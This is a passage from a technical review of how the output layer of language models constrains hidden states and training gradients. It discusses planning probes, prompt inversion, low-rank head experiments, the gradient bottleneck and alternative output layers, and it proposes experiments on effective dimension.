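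Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two other processes and used linear regression to look for belief states in the residual stream. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, and its belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A two-dimensional projection of the 64-dimensional final hidden state closely reproduced the fractal.

The other process emits two random bits and then their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The distances between the model's representations of these states correlated closely with the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), but only weakly with the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

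For the XOR process, Shai and colleagues recovered this geometry by regression only when they combined the residual streams of all layers. The final layer alone did not contain it, which makes sense because only the unembedding reads the final hidden state, and distinctions that don't affect the next token are of no use there. So a small effective dimension at the end of the network would be compatible with a richer computation in earlier layers.

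These models had vocabularies of two or three tokens, and combining layers gives a regression more coordinates to fit with. Shai and colleagues tested whether the geometry is present, but not whether the model uses it.

### How later tokens shape earlier states

A model trained to predict the next token learns to keep information for later positions because gradients from later tokens travel back along the attention paths that carry it. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) divides the training signal for a state into three parts. The direct part comes from the next token, and the "pre-cached" part comes from later tokens through keys and values. The third part bypasses the state but changes weights that the model uses at every position.

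To measure the value of pre-caching, researchers trained small models on children's stories while blocking gradients from each loss to the states at other positions. The models could still read earlier positions, but training did not reward preparing information there for later predictions. Their average loss was 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary models. Linear probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both, so simple syntax doesn't seem to require pre-caching.

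Rofin and colleagues also studied a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Probes recovered the squares that affect the next legal moves more accurately than the irrelevant squares, but recovered both better than chance. The direct signal had no measurable influence on how the model represented the irrelevant squares, but the other two parts of the signal did have one.

The gradient from each later loss still passes through the same unembedding. Attention therefore gives an earlier state more sources of training signal, but it doesn't restore the error patterns that the unembedding filters out.

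Information about future tokens can also be a by-product of predicting the next one. In Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues compared features whose removal mostly affected the next prediction with features whose removal mostly affected later ones. The second group contributed less to a linear probe trained to predict tokens further ahead. They conclude that look-ahead arises mainly because predicting nearby tokens requires similar features. A successful probe for a future token is therefore weak evidence that the model computes information specifically to predict that token later.

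### Planned rhymes

Rhymes are a stronger test, because a writer can choose the last word of a line before the words that lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues (2025, *Transformer Circuits Thread*) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used a separately trained network to break the model's activity into interpretable features, and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began.

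The next token was "His", which carries no information about rabbits, so the plan must have reached the end of the line at least partly through keys and values. Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the words before the rhyme to ones that led toward "habit". When Lindsey and colleagues tried to steer the model toward "green" instead, only changes at the line break had an effect. In 25 other poems, adding features for a new word made the line end with that word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

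Other models may not store a plan at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) replaced the state at one position with the state from a prompt with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, doing this at the line break in layer 33 produced the other rhyme in 63% of samples (95% interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, although a linear probe could read the coming rhyme there. Replacing the state at the rhyme word at the end of the first line did change the rhyme, so these two models kept reading the rhyme from that word. On ordinary text, probes for the token eight positions ahead did no better than guesses based on token frequency.

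In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and describe implicit planning as universal. They added a vector at a single position near the end of the first line, which changed both the second line's rhyme and the words before it. Gemma 2 9B, for example, changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". But they chose whichever position and layer worked best. When that position was the first line's rhyme word, the vector may have changed how the model processed that line rather than changing a stored plan.

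*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition of planning, which requires the same representation to cause both the planned word and the wording that prepares for it. By this standard, models often identify a rhyme early but seldom plan far ahead. The disagreement is about how much models plan. The information travels through attention whether a model stores a plan or looks up the rhyme word again.

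Developers can also train a hidden state directly to carry information about later tokens. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) explains that in multi-token prediction, extra modules produce another hidden state for each additional token, and the same unembedding turns each of these states into probabilities. The modules can learn to transform information that the unembedding can't use for the next token into a form it can use. *LightMTP* (2026) trains the model to predict later hidden states instead of later tokens, so this extra training signal doesn't pass through the unembedding.

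*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) argues that multi-token prediction can teach a model shortcuts that break the rules of the task, because it makes the states of histories that lead to the same future token more similar, whatever happens in between.

### What the last state retains

Although sampling discards most of the final hidden state, the state itself identifies the whole prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost surely give different states at the last position. For prompts s and s′ and model parameters θ, consider the squared distance

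g(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

With smooth components such as the GELU activation function, g is a real-analytic function of the parameters, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with zero volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because some weights keep the two prompts apart, for instance by making the last position attend to the first token that differs. Randomly initialized weights therefore fall outside this set with probability 1. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that a finite number of ordinary gradient steps cannot map a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume, so the result still holds after training.

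They then searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found none. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, far above their collision threshold of one millionth. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found none. Models with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits had no collisions either. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) likewise reports no exact collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits.

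A one-to-one map from prompts to hidden states can still use very few dimensions. Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens, numbered 0 to 9, and a model stores the three-token prompt 3, 1, 4 as the single number 0.314. This number identifies every three-token prompt uniquely, but no linear function of it gives the second token. Proving that prompts stay distinct therefore doesn't rule out a small effective dimension or show that the unembedding can use the information.

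The proof also assumes exact real numbers. A state of 4,096 coordinates with 16 bits each has at most 2^65,536 values, which is fewer than the number of possible sequences of about 3,900 Llama tokens. Some prompts of that length or longer must therefore share a state, though most possible sequences of that length would be gibberish.

Recovering the prompt in practice is harder than showing that only one prompt fits. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until the resulting state matches the observed one. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average, but it needed the states at all positions. They left to future work an efficient method that uses only the last state.

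Since the unembedding loses almost no information, the full next-token distribution should also reveal much about the prompt. Morris and colleagues confirmed this in *Language Model Inversion* (2023) by training a separate model to reconstruct prompts from next-token probabilities. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), Nazir, Finlayson and Morris used the distributions from several generation steps. Because of the rank limit, they could compress each distribution to about d numbers with a linear map and lose nothing. *PTP* (2026) uses only the response text, which has to pass through the token channel, but a long response can reveal far more than a single token.

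Identifying a prompt and predicting its continuation rely on different properties of the hidden state. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) found the 128 directions at mid-depth to which the loss was most sensitive. Across ten models, these directions accounted for roughly as much of the distance between neighboring prompts as 128 random directions would.

Bell also tested whether the sensitive directions were enough for prediction. In three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, keeping only these 128 directions changed the next-token distribution by 5 to 10 nats, while removing them changed it by 0.06 to 0.20 nats. Predictions in these models therefore can't depend on those directions alone, even though small changes along them have the largest effects. The pattern reversed in GPT-2 models. Bell's estimate of the directions in the larger models was also unstable because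 it used only 200 samples.

### Feeding the hidden state back

One way to measure what the token channel costs is to remove it. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, a method that feeds the final hidden state back into the first layer in place of a token's embedding. With K such steps between question and answer, the model computes

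hₜ = F(x, e₁, …, eₜ),  eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

where x is the question, F the transformer up to its final hidden state, and g either leaves the state unchanged or applies a learned map. After K steps the model goes back to choosing tokens. Each step still gives the calculation another pass through all the layers, as a written token would, but it passes on d numbers instead of 17 bits.

A continuous state can keep several possible next steps open, whereas a written chain of thought has to commit to one. Hao and colleagues found that Coconut explored alternatives in parallel and outperformed written reasoning on certain logic tasks that need a lot of search. One would expect a narrow channel to hurt performance most on such tasks. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites the result to help argue that reasoning takes place in hidden states, but acknowledges that some of the comparisons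 it relies on don't control for the amount of computation.

Later interventions suggest that a wide channel can go unused. *CALR* (2026) tested a system that reasons in continuous states before it answers. Deleting or randomizing those states lowered accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01, but replacing them with the states from a different problem left it at 0.42, and replacing them with a constant left it at 0.43. The model needed the states as a signal to answer, but they carried no useful information about the particular problem. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) similarly argues from causal tests in chess that the trained weights matter more than the supposed scratchpad of continuous states.

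Coconut feeds the hidden state back directly, which removes both the unembedding and the choice of a single token, so even a clear advantage for Coconut would not show that the unembedding is responsible. Soft Thinking, which *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes alongside Coconut, removes only the choice. It computes the usual probabilities and feeds back an average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. In the toy example, the next step would receive 53% of the embedding of "cup" and 36% of that of "glass", so it would have information about how close the two were. If Soft Thinking recovered most of Coconut's advantage under equal training and computation, that advantage would come mainly from not committing to one token.

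## Training models with narrower or different output layers

Retraining a model after changing its output layer shows whether the layer's width affects what the model learns. Such experiments provide evidence about the limit on the rank of the logits and the loss of training signal during backpropagation. They also give an estimate of how many directions of the final hidden state are needed for ordinary text.

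### Heads of restricted rank

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, froze the layers of several Pythia models and Llama-7B and trained new output layers on their final hidden states, using about 150 million tokens for each. Each new output layer was a product of two matrices, W = AB. B reduces the d coordinates of the hidden state to r numbers, and A turns those into V logits, so the logits can depend on at most r directions of the hidden state.

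Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, got noticeably worse once r fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. Godey and colleagues conclude that the head is not a major limitation for wide models but may limit the performance of narrow ones, however good their hidden states are.

The frozen layers were trained with a full-width head, so they may have spread information over more directions than necessary. The figure of 1,000 could therefore be too high for a network trained with a narrow head from the start.

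Godey and colleagues also estimated the dimension of the text itself. They counted how often each token followed each four-token sequence and arranged the probabilities in a table. An approximation of rank 1,000 to 2,000 halved the error, but the error became negligible only at rank 10,000 to 15,000. These ranks probably overstate the dimension of language, because a sequence that occurs once produces a row with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Such rows raise the rank even if the true probabilities follow a simple pattern.

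### Why 1,000 directions and four can both be right

Guda's estimates of about four dimensions, or fewer than 20 for the whole interface, count the dimensions along which states differ within a small set of prompts. A restricted head has to use the same r directions for all web text, so its need for 1,000 does not necessarily conflict with those estimates. For example, if each kind of text needed four directions of its own, 250 kinds would need 1,000 in total.

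The participation ratio gives little weight to directions along which the states vary little, so it can be about four even if prediction depends on 1,000 directions. By contrast, a restricted head does worse whenever it leaves out a direction that matters for prediction, even if the states vary little along it.

The results conflict only if Guda's figure describes one fixed set of directions that all predictions share. A head of rank 20 could then capture all the necessary information, and perplexity would not start rising at a rank of 1,000. Both results could hold if each prediction depends on a few directions that vary with context.

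### Small models that get worse late in training

Small models sometimes get worse near the end of a long training run, a decline that Godey and colleagues call saturation. Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters reached their lowest loss before training ended. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Pythia-160M's perplexity rose from 24.6 at its best checkpoint to 32.9 at the final one.

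Around the same time, the final hidden states of the smallest models began to point in similar directions. The singular values of their unembeddings had gradually become more equal, then abruptly changed so that one was much larger than the rest. Godey and colleagues suggest that this collapse occurs because a narrow head has difficulty mapping hidden states to the high-rank distribution of natural text.

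The timing supports a connection between saturation and the alignment of final states, but doesn't establish its cause. The 410-million-parameter model also saturated, but only models with 160 million parameters or fewer had strongly aligned final states. Godey and colleagues studied few saturated models, and the similarly small OPT-125M showed no strong alignment. Still, predictions got worse in the models whose final states narrowed, so the narrowing doesn't look like an efficient way to organize information.

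### How the gradient narrows

In *Lost in Backpropagation* (posted March 2026, published at COLM), Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer limits training more than it limits what a model can express. Their derivation follows one training step. Let H hold one hidden state per context, and G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. Each row of G is the predicted distribution for one context minus the observed one, weighted by how often that context occurs.

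If training could adjust each state independently, a step with learning rate η would change the states and the unembedding as follows:

H′ = H − ηGW

W′ = W − ηGᵀH

For a small η, the logits HWᵀ then change by approximately

−η(GWWᵀ + HHᵀG)

The first term comes from changing the states and the second from changing the unembedding. Each has rank at most d, so their sum has rank at most 2d. The gradient G can have a much higher rank. Suppose k different tokens each appear as the only observed continuation of some context. In those contexts, the error is negative for the observed token and positive for every other token. Godey and Artzi use this sign pattern to prove that G has rank at least k, up to a maximum of V − 1. When this rank exceeds 2d, no training step can change all the logits in exact proportion to G.

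The toy model from the first section shows what each term does when the correct token is "cup". The table gives the changes in the logits divided by η, leaving out the effect of normalization.

| Token | Opposite of the logit gradient | Change through the state | Change through the unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | +0.47 | +1.05 | +0.93 |
| glass | −0.36 | −0.60 | −0.71 |
| bowl | −0.11 | +0.11 | −0.22 |
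| Tuesday | −0.00 | −0.23 | −0.00 |

In the toy example, the logit for "bowl" should fall. Updating the state raises it, because the weights tie it to the logits for "cup" and "glass", but updating the unembedding lowers it. For a single context, the unembedding's update moves the logits exactly against the gradient, scaled by the squared length of the state (2 here), so it includes the part of the gradient that cannot reach the state. With many contexts, the logits no longer move exactly against the gradient, because an update for one context also changes the logits of others with similar states.

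### Whether the discarded part is useful

Godey and Artzi measured 95–99% of the gradient's norm in the discarded part, which is close to what the dimensions alone imply. A random 4,096-dimensional subspace of Llama-3.1-8B's 128,256-dimensional logit space would keep on average 3.2% of the squared norm, which puts 98% of the norm in the discarded part. *Gradient Bottleneck*, the description Godey and Artzi published with their trained models, also reports that the learned head behaves like a random projection.

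A better projection could keep more of the logit gradient than the learned output head does. In Pythia-1B, fewer than 1,000 well-chosen components can express 70% of the gradient, though reaching 99.9% takes up to 30,000 for a batch of 500,000 tokens. The head discards so much partly because it is narrow and partly because it doesn't line up with the strongest components.

But the discarded part is not information that the layers could have used immediately. Write g⊥ for it, so that Wᵀg⊥ = 0. Any change δ in the state moves the logits by Wδ, and

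(Wδ) · g⊥ = δ · (Wᵀg⊥) = 0

With W fixed, no change in the state can move the logits along g⊥, even if the layers receive g⊥ in full. The gradient that reaches the state is the exact gradient of the loss with respect to that state. It is small compared with the logit gradient because the state can move the logits in only d of the V directions.

Part of the logit gradient is also sampling noise. If the toy model's probabilities were exactly right, "cup" would still be the next token 53% of the time. Each occurrence of "cup" would produce a gradient of length 0.60, and each "glass" one of length 0.84, but over many examples the gradients would average to zero. Godey and Artzi's proof that gradients have a high rank near convergence relies on this difference between a smooth predicted distribution and the few tokens in a batch, so a high rank doesn't show that much is left to learn.

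Godey and Artzi give examples of how the projection distorts the signal. In GPT-2 models, when "May" is the correct next token in a date, the projected gradient also favors other months and the tokens "Might", "Must" and "Mayhem". When the correct token is "1907", it favors nearby years and unrelated fragments such as "metry".

They also compared changing the logits directly with changing them through the state. For logit changes of equal length, the direct change was orders of magnitude more effective at lowering the loss. For very small steps, cosine similarities of 0.1 to 0.3 would imply only about a 3- to 10-fold difference. The larger gap must come from bigger steps or from the uneven way W stretches the update. In either case, the state cannot make the direct change, so the comparison doesn't show that the layers receive the wrong gradient.

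### Eight models that differ only in the output layer

For a more direct test, Godey and Artzi trained eight models, each with about 2 billion parameters, six layers and a hidden width of 4,096. They again built the head as the product AB and varied only its rank, from 32 to 4,096. Unlike in the 2024 experiment, they trained the layers together with the head, so the layers could learn to encode the information the head uses in the available directions. Each model had a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and trained on about 11 billion tokens of web text.

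The paper plots validation losses without listing their values, but it gives these final results on other tests. The third column is the difference in average loss, calculated from the Lambada perplexities. The last column is the average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks, weighted by benchmark size.

| Rank of the head | Lambada perplexity | Extra loss over rank 4,096 (nats) | Benchmark accuracy |
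|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 406.6 | 2.39 | 41.4% |
| 64 | 129.7 | 1.25 | 43.9% |
| 128 | 73.2 | 0.67 | 44.9% |
| 256 | 47.9 | 0.25 | 47.2% |
| 512 | 43.3 | 0.15 | 47.7% |
| 1,024 | 38.1 | 0.02 | 48.5% |
| 2,048 | 37.6 | 0.01 | 48.9% |
| 4,096 | 37.3 | 0 | 49.4% |

On Lambada, most of the benefit of a wider head comes before rank 1,024, which is close to the threshold for frozen states, so freezing the layers can't be the main reason for that threshold. The model with a 32-dimensional output predicted far worse than the others, even though its training was designed around that size. This is strong evidence against a single region of fewer than 20 dimensions for all predictions.

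The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final validation loss after 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth as many as the rank-32 model needed. These were the highest and lowest ranks tested, and no ordinary 2-billion-parameter model has a head of rank 32. The rank-2,048 and rank-4,096 models had the same benchmark accuracy after 5 billion tokens and differed by 0.55 points at the end of training. Godey and Artzi report consistent gaps in validation loss between ranks, up to the highest.

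Performance gaps in this suite can't be attributed to the gradient bottleneck alone, as the model description does, because a low-rank head also limits which logits the model can produce. This limit matters despite the proof that two dimensions are enough for the most likely token, since the loss depends on the whole distribution. The head's size also changes, from about 1.7 million parameters at rank 32 to 218 million at rank 4,096. No head was wider than the network itself, so the experiment shows how much narrowing an ordinary output layer hurts performance but not whether widening it would help.

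### Narrowing only the backward signal

Murugan separated these effects in an August 2026 reply. One set of models computed ordinary logits and updated the unembedding normally, but passed only a low-rank version of the gradient back to the earlier layers. Murugan rescaled this gradient to its usual size and compared these models with ones that had low-rank heads, which restrict both the logits and the gradient.

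| Model | Rank kept | Extra loss, backward only | Extra loss, low-rank head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 32, predicts bytes | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| Width 32, predicts bytes | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| Width 32, predicts bytes | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| Width 96, predicts subwords | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

In Murugan's experiments, restricting the gradient alone did a third to two-thirds as much damage as using a low-rank head. Much of the damage in Godey and Artzi's suite could therefore come from the forward computation. The proportions may differ at their scale, since Murugan's larger model had 2.26 million parameters and trained on 1.23 million tokens. Removing gradient directions that normally reach the hidden state also doesn't show what would happen if the directions that normally don't reach it could.

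Murugan also removed the discarded part of the gradient from the unembedding's own update. This raised the loss by 0.625 nats, more than any other change to the byte model, so ordinary training relies on that part.

A third test increased the number of output classes from 256 to 4,096 by adding classes that were never correct. The loss barely changed, but this is weak evidence against a gradient bottleneck. Unlike rare tokens in a real vocabulary, the added classes never occur, so a model can quickly learn to give them almost no probability. After that, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

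### A simple language that becomes hard to learn

Godey and Artzi's other main evidence comes from SpamLang, an artificial language in which every sequence repeats one symbol, so the model only has to predict the symbol it has just seen. They trained a transformer of width 576 with different vocabulary sizes. It had more difficulty as the vocabulary grew, although it could in principle represent the solution at every size.

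Murugan points out that the number of examples per symbol also changed. The training run had 41 million tokens in sequences of 64, so with 131,072 symbols, each symbol appeared in only about five independent sequences. To test the effect of repetition, Murugan trained a small model without attention to map each symbol to another one. The model reached 100% accuracy with 128 separate examples per symbol, but only 26.6% with two examples per symbol repeated 64 times each, even though the number of training tokens was the same.

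This explains why repeated tokens are poor substitutes for separate examples, but Murugan's task is harder to generalize than SpamLang because its arbitrary mapping has to be learned symbol by symbol, while SpamLang's copying follows one rule. If the input embedding and the unembedding share their weights, a model can copy a symbol by passing its embedding through to the output. The symbol's own row will usually give the highest logit, even if the model has rarely seen that symbol. Godey and Artzi tried shared weights and saw no strong effect. The small number of examples may therefore be only part of the reason for the failure.

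### Adding a second route

Godey and Artzi tried to improve the gradient by keeping the unembedding's rows closer to orthogonal, by adding a loss for misalignment and by sending feedback through a different matrix. All three slowed training. Their October 2026 paper, *Copy-Paste Language Models*, instead adds a second output that can point to an earlier token and copy it. The probability of token i becomes

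pᵢ = (1 − λ)pᵢ(vocabulary) + λpᵢ(copy)

where the model computes λ from the context. If the ordinary head gives "cup" a probability of 0.2, the copying head gives it 0.9 and λ is 0.5, the final probability is 0.55. Errors in copying also send gradients to the states at earlier positions, which provides a route around the unembedding.

Godey and Artzi's copying head let models with 1.7 billion parameters and full attention reach the ordinary model's final loss 1.25 times faster, and raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 62.5% to 63.1%. It added about 0.5% more parameters and 3% more computation. In models whose attention covered only the last 256 tokens, training was twice as fast, but the copying head also gave these models access to text that their layers could no longer attend to.

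Predictions also improved for tokens that the model didn't copy. Godey and Artzi attribute most of the benefit to the new gradient route, citing targeted interventions as evidence. However, the new head also changes which distributions the model can express and makes copying easier. In smaller models, a pointer with 64 dimensions worked about as well as one with 2,048. The pointer reads each state through two matrices, one for choosing which earlier token to copy and one for matching that state against later choices. With 64 dimensions in each matrix, the gradient it sends back to a state can span at most 128 dimensions. If the main benefit came from the width of the extra route, one would expect the wider pointer to do better.

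### Mixtures and sigsoftmax

Earlier replacements for the output layer aimed to raise the rank of the log-probabilities. The mixture of softmaxes that Yang and colleagues proposed computes several vectors hₖ from the final state, turns each into a distribution and averages them:

p = Σ πₖ softmax(Whₖ)

If d = 1 and three tokens have the rows −1, 0 and 1, no single state can rank both outer tokens above the middle one. But the state −3 gives the first token a probability of 0.95, the state 3 gives the third token the same probability, and the average of the two distributions is about (0.476, 0.047, 0.476). Yang and colleagues reported better perplexity than earlier recurrent models, but their method requires computing a full distribution over the vocabulary for every component.

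Sigsoftmax avoids that cost by multiplying each exponential by a sigmoid before normalizing:

pᵢ ∝ exp(ℓᵢ) / (1 + exp(−ℓᵢ))

With sigsoftmax, the log-probabilities are no longer linear in the state, so their rank can exceed d. *Sigsoftmax* reported lower perplexity than ordinary softmax in recurrent models. But sigsoftmax increases with the logit, so it ranks tokens in the same order as softmax. A token that can never rank first with softmax still can't rank first, and if the word vectors form an exact analogy, "king" and "woman" still can't both outrank "queen" and "man".

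Neither method enlarges the state. Godey and Artzi show that for any function from d coordinates to V logits, the matrix of derivatives has rank at most d, so backpropagation can carry at most d directions of the logit gradient back to the state. A different function could still carry back a better set of directions.

### Predicting a token in several parts

*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) replaces the single choice among V tokens with several smaller choices. In its main configuration, four hash functions give each token a signature of four numbers, each between 0 and 16,383. Tokens may share some of these numbers, but no two have the same full signature.

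The model predicts the first number from the final hidden state. It then averages the embeddings of the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities, and uses the result to update the state before predicting the second number. It repeats this for the remaining two numbers. A token's score is the product of the probabilities of its four numbers. When generating text, the model normalizes these scores over real tokens.

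Xue and colleagues compared this design with ordinary transformers on ten benchmarks. With 1 billion parameters, it did better on nine, and Lambada accuracy rose from 30.4% to 35.3%. With 3 billion, it did better on all ten, and Lambada accuracy rose from 28.6% to 37.3%. The ordinary transformer did worse on Lambada with 3 billion parameters than with 1 billion, so poor training of the larger baseline may have exaggerated the gain at that size. These results come from one training run per model.

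The main configuration has 138 million embedding parameters, about twice the ordinary model's 65 million. A version with as many embedding parameters as the ordinary model still reached 35.8% on Lambada at the 1-billion-parameter scale, so the extra parameters don't explain that gain. Inference took only about 1% longer. The design also let Xue and colleagues expand the vocabulary from 32,000 to 48,000 tokens without adding parameters.

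They attribute the improvement mainly to a higher limit on rank, which they put at four times the hidden width, or 8,192 for a width of 2,048. Their architecture cannot reach that limit. Each update between predictions passes through a layer with only 64 dimensions, and the rest of the state carries over unchanged. If c is the original state and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the updates, the score before normalization is

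c · (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄) + u₁ · (w₂ + w₃ + w₄) + u₂ · (w₃ + w₄) + u₃ · w₄

where w₁ to w₄ are the vectors for the four numbers in a token's signature. The first term contributes a rank of at most 2,048 and each of the others at most 64, for a total of 2,240. This is only 9% above the ordinary limit.

The results at different sizes also fit the rank explanation poorly. At the 100-million scale, where the hidden width was only 768, the hash models didn't consistently beat ordinary ones, and adding four layers to an ordinary model worked better on most tasks. If the main benefit came from relieving the rank limit, it should be clearest in the narrowest model. Sharing embeddings or predicting each token gradually may matter more.

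Xue and colleagues measured accuracy and how well hidden states reflected similarities between rare words, but not how many dimensions those states occupied. The papers on restricted heads, mixtures, sigsoftmax and copying also don't report whether changing the output layer changed the effective dimension of the final hidden states.

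## Experiments that would settle the question

There are at least three possible explanations for the few dimensions that Guda counted, and they differ in what would have to change for the count to rise:

- The readout explanation is that the linear readout and the final normalization force trained models to keep whatever matters for prediction in a few directions. A different output layer would then raise the count.
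- The prompt explanation is that the states vary along few directions because the prompts, or natural text in general, call for few distinctions. More varied text would then raise the count.
- The measurement explanation is that predictions depend on many directions, but the participation ratio gives nearly all its weight to the few with the most variance. A different way of counting would then raise the count.

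More than one of these explanations can be partly right. For example, similar prompts could have kept the true dimension low, while weighting by variance lowered the estimate further. A useful experiment therefore changes the output layer, the prompts or the method of estimating the dimension, and holds the other two fixed as far as possible.

Guda proposed replacing the prediction direction with other directions and asked others to check much wider models. The rest of the designs below are new, although researchers have already run parts of some of them.

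Any test also needs a definition of "narrow region" under which the claim could be false. Guda explains that the region has a fixed width but not a fixed set of directions. But if the directions can vary freely between prompts, one direction is always enough, namely the line from the average state to each prompt's state. The claim can be tested only if it requires directions chosen on some prompts to work on others.

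### Replacing the prediction direction

Anyone can rerun Guda's public code on the same models and prompts, but remove something other than the predicted token's row from each state:

- the row of the runner-up token
- the row of a random token that is about as common as the predicted one
- the row of the token that the model predicts for a different prompt
- a new random direction for each prompt
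- one random direction for all prompts

Exchanging tokens between prompts is the strictest of these controls because it removes the same set of rows as the original procedure, but from the wrong states. This control requires the diverse prompt set because many of the constrained questions share the answer "Yes" or "No".

The random directions should also remove as much of each state as the prediction direction does. Let ĥ be the state scaled to length 1, a its dot product with the prediction direction, and z a random vector of length 1 perpendicular to ĥ. The direction

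v = aĥ + √(1 − a²) z

then has the same angle to the state as the prediction direction has. Repeating the procedure with 100 such draws shows how often chance alone matches the original result.

Each version removes only one direction out of thousands from each state, so the number of dimensions will hardly change. The folding gradient is more informative, since a control ordered by variance alone reproduced only part of it. If the model's own prediction organizes the states, the gradient should be steepest for the predicted token, less steep for the runner-up, and even less steep for unrelated tokens and random directions. Under the other two explanations, any direction that varies from prompt to prompt should produce an equally steep gradient.

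This experiment tests only whether the prediction direction is special. Even a clear advantage for the predicted token wouldn't show that the readout keeps the region narrow. Guda acknowledges that a narrow region with no special direction would satisfy the readout argument just as well.

### Using more prompts, and more kinds of prompts

Some of the existing counts may be too low because the samples were small. At about 70% depth, the 96 open-ended prompts gave an average participation ratio of 22.4 for everything outside the prediction direction, which the approximate correction for sample size raises to about 29. Guda also mentions a count of 59 for Mixtral on these prompts, which the same correction raises to about 156. These values are rough, but 96 prompts are clearly too few to measure a dimension in the hundreds.

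A larger experiment would collect final hidden states after normalization from one model, such as Llama-3.1-8B, with only one state from each document. The documents should include web text, code, mathematics, dialogue and several languages. Storing 300,000 states of 4,096 coordinates each would take only about 2.5 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

The participation ratio can't exceed d, so it has to level off eventually, and leveling off is no evidence of a bottleneck. What matters is the level, and whether it rises when the mixture becomes broader. This calls for two series of measurements:

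1. Keep the mixture the same and increase the number of prompts from 300 to 300,000.
2. Keep the number at 100,000 and increase the number of distinct sources from one to 1,000.

As a control, 100,000 paraphrases of a few hundred questions would show the effect of using many prompts without variety. Guda has already run a small version of the second series.

If the readout forces a narrow region, the ratio should stay below about 20 however broad the mixture is. If the prompts are responsible, the ratio should rise as new kinds of text are added. If the measurement is responsible, the ratio may stay low, but other counts, such as the number of directions that cover 99% of the variance, should be much higher, and removing a few coordinates with very large variance should raise the ratio sharply.

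If the ratio settled at, say, 60 for every broad mixture, the result would be ambiguous. Natural text might require only about 60 directions of large variance, or the output layer might allow no more than that. Only changing the output layer could distinguish these explanations.

### Keeping only k directions of the final hidden state

The most direct test of a causal bottleneck is to delete everything outside a small region and see whether the prediction survives. Let μ be the average normalized state and Pₖ the projection onto k chosen directions. The edited state is

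hₖ = μ + Pₖ(h − μ)

When k = 0, every prompt gets the same prediction, and when k = d, the predictions are unchanged. The experiment gives a curve of KL(p‖pₖ) against k, where p is the original prediction and pₖ is the prediction from the edited state. The edit comes after the normalization, so rescaling does not complicate the result.

The curve depends on how one chooses the directions. Principal component analysis ranks them by variance, and the singular values of the unembedding rank them by amplification. To rank them by their effect on the prediction, one can use the score that Xu computes for each singular direction vᵢ:

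κᵢ = average over prompts of ½ ((h − μ) · vᵢ)² Varₚ(Wvᵢ)

The first factor after the ½ is large if states vary along the direction. The second is large if a step in that direction changes the logits of likely tokens by different amounts.

This score assumes small changes and considers one direction at a time, but keeping 20 of 4,096 directions removes 99.5% of them at once. A fourth curve should therefore use directions found by gradient descent to minimize the KL divergence itself. A fifth should use random directions as the baseline. Every curve must be tested on prompts that were not used to choose its directions.

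The toy model shows why ranking by variance isn't enough. Suppose half of all prompts call for a container and have a first coordinate of 1.4, and the other half call for "Tuesday" and have a first coordinate of −1.4. In each half, the second coordinate is 0.2 for a quarter of the prompts and −0.2 for the rest.

The first coordinate has a variance of 1.96, and the second has a mean of −0.1 and a variance of 0.03. The first direction covers 98.5% of the variance, so anyone who keeps just enough directions to cover 95% will keep only that one. The participation ratio is 1.03, so by that measure too the states are practically one-dimensional.

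For the prompt about milk, with the state (1.4, 0.2), the possible edits give these predictions:

| Directions kept | Edited state | cup | glass | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | (1.4, 0.2) | 53% | 36% | 0 |
| first only | (1.4, −0.1) | 40% | 49% | 0.040 |
| second only | (0, 0.2) | 30% | 20% | 0.41 |

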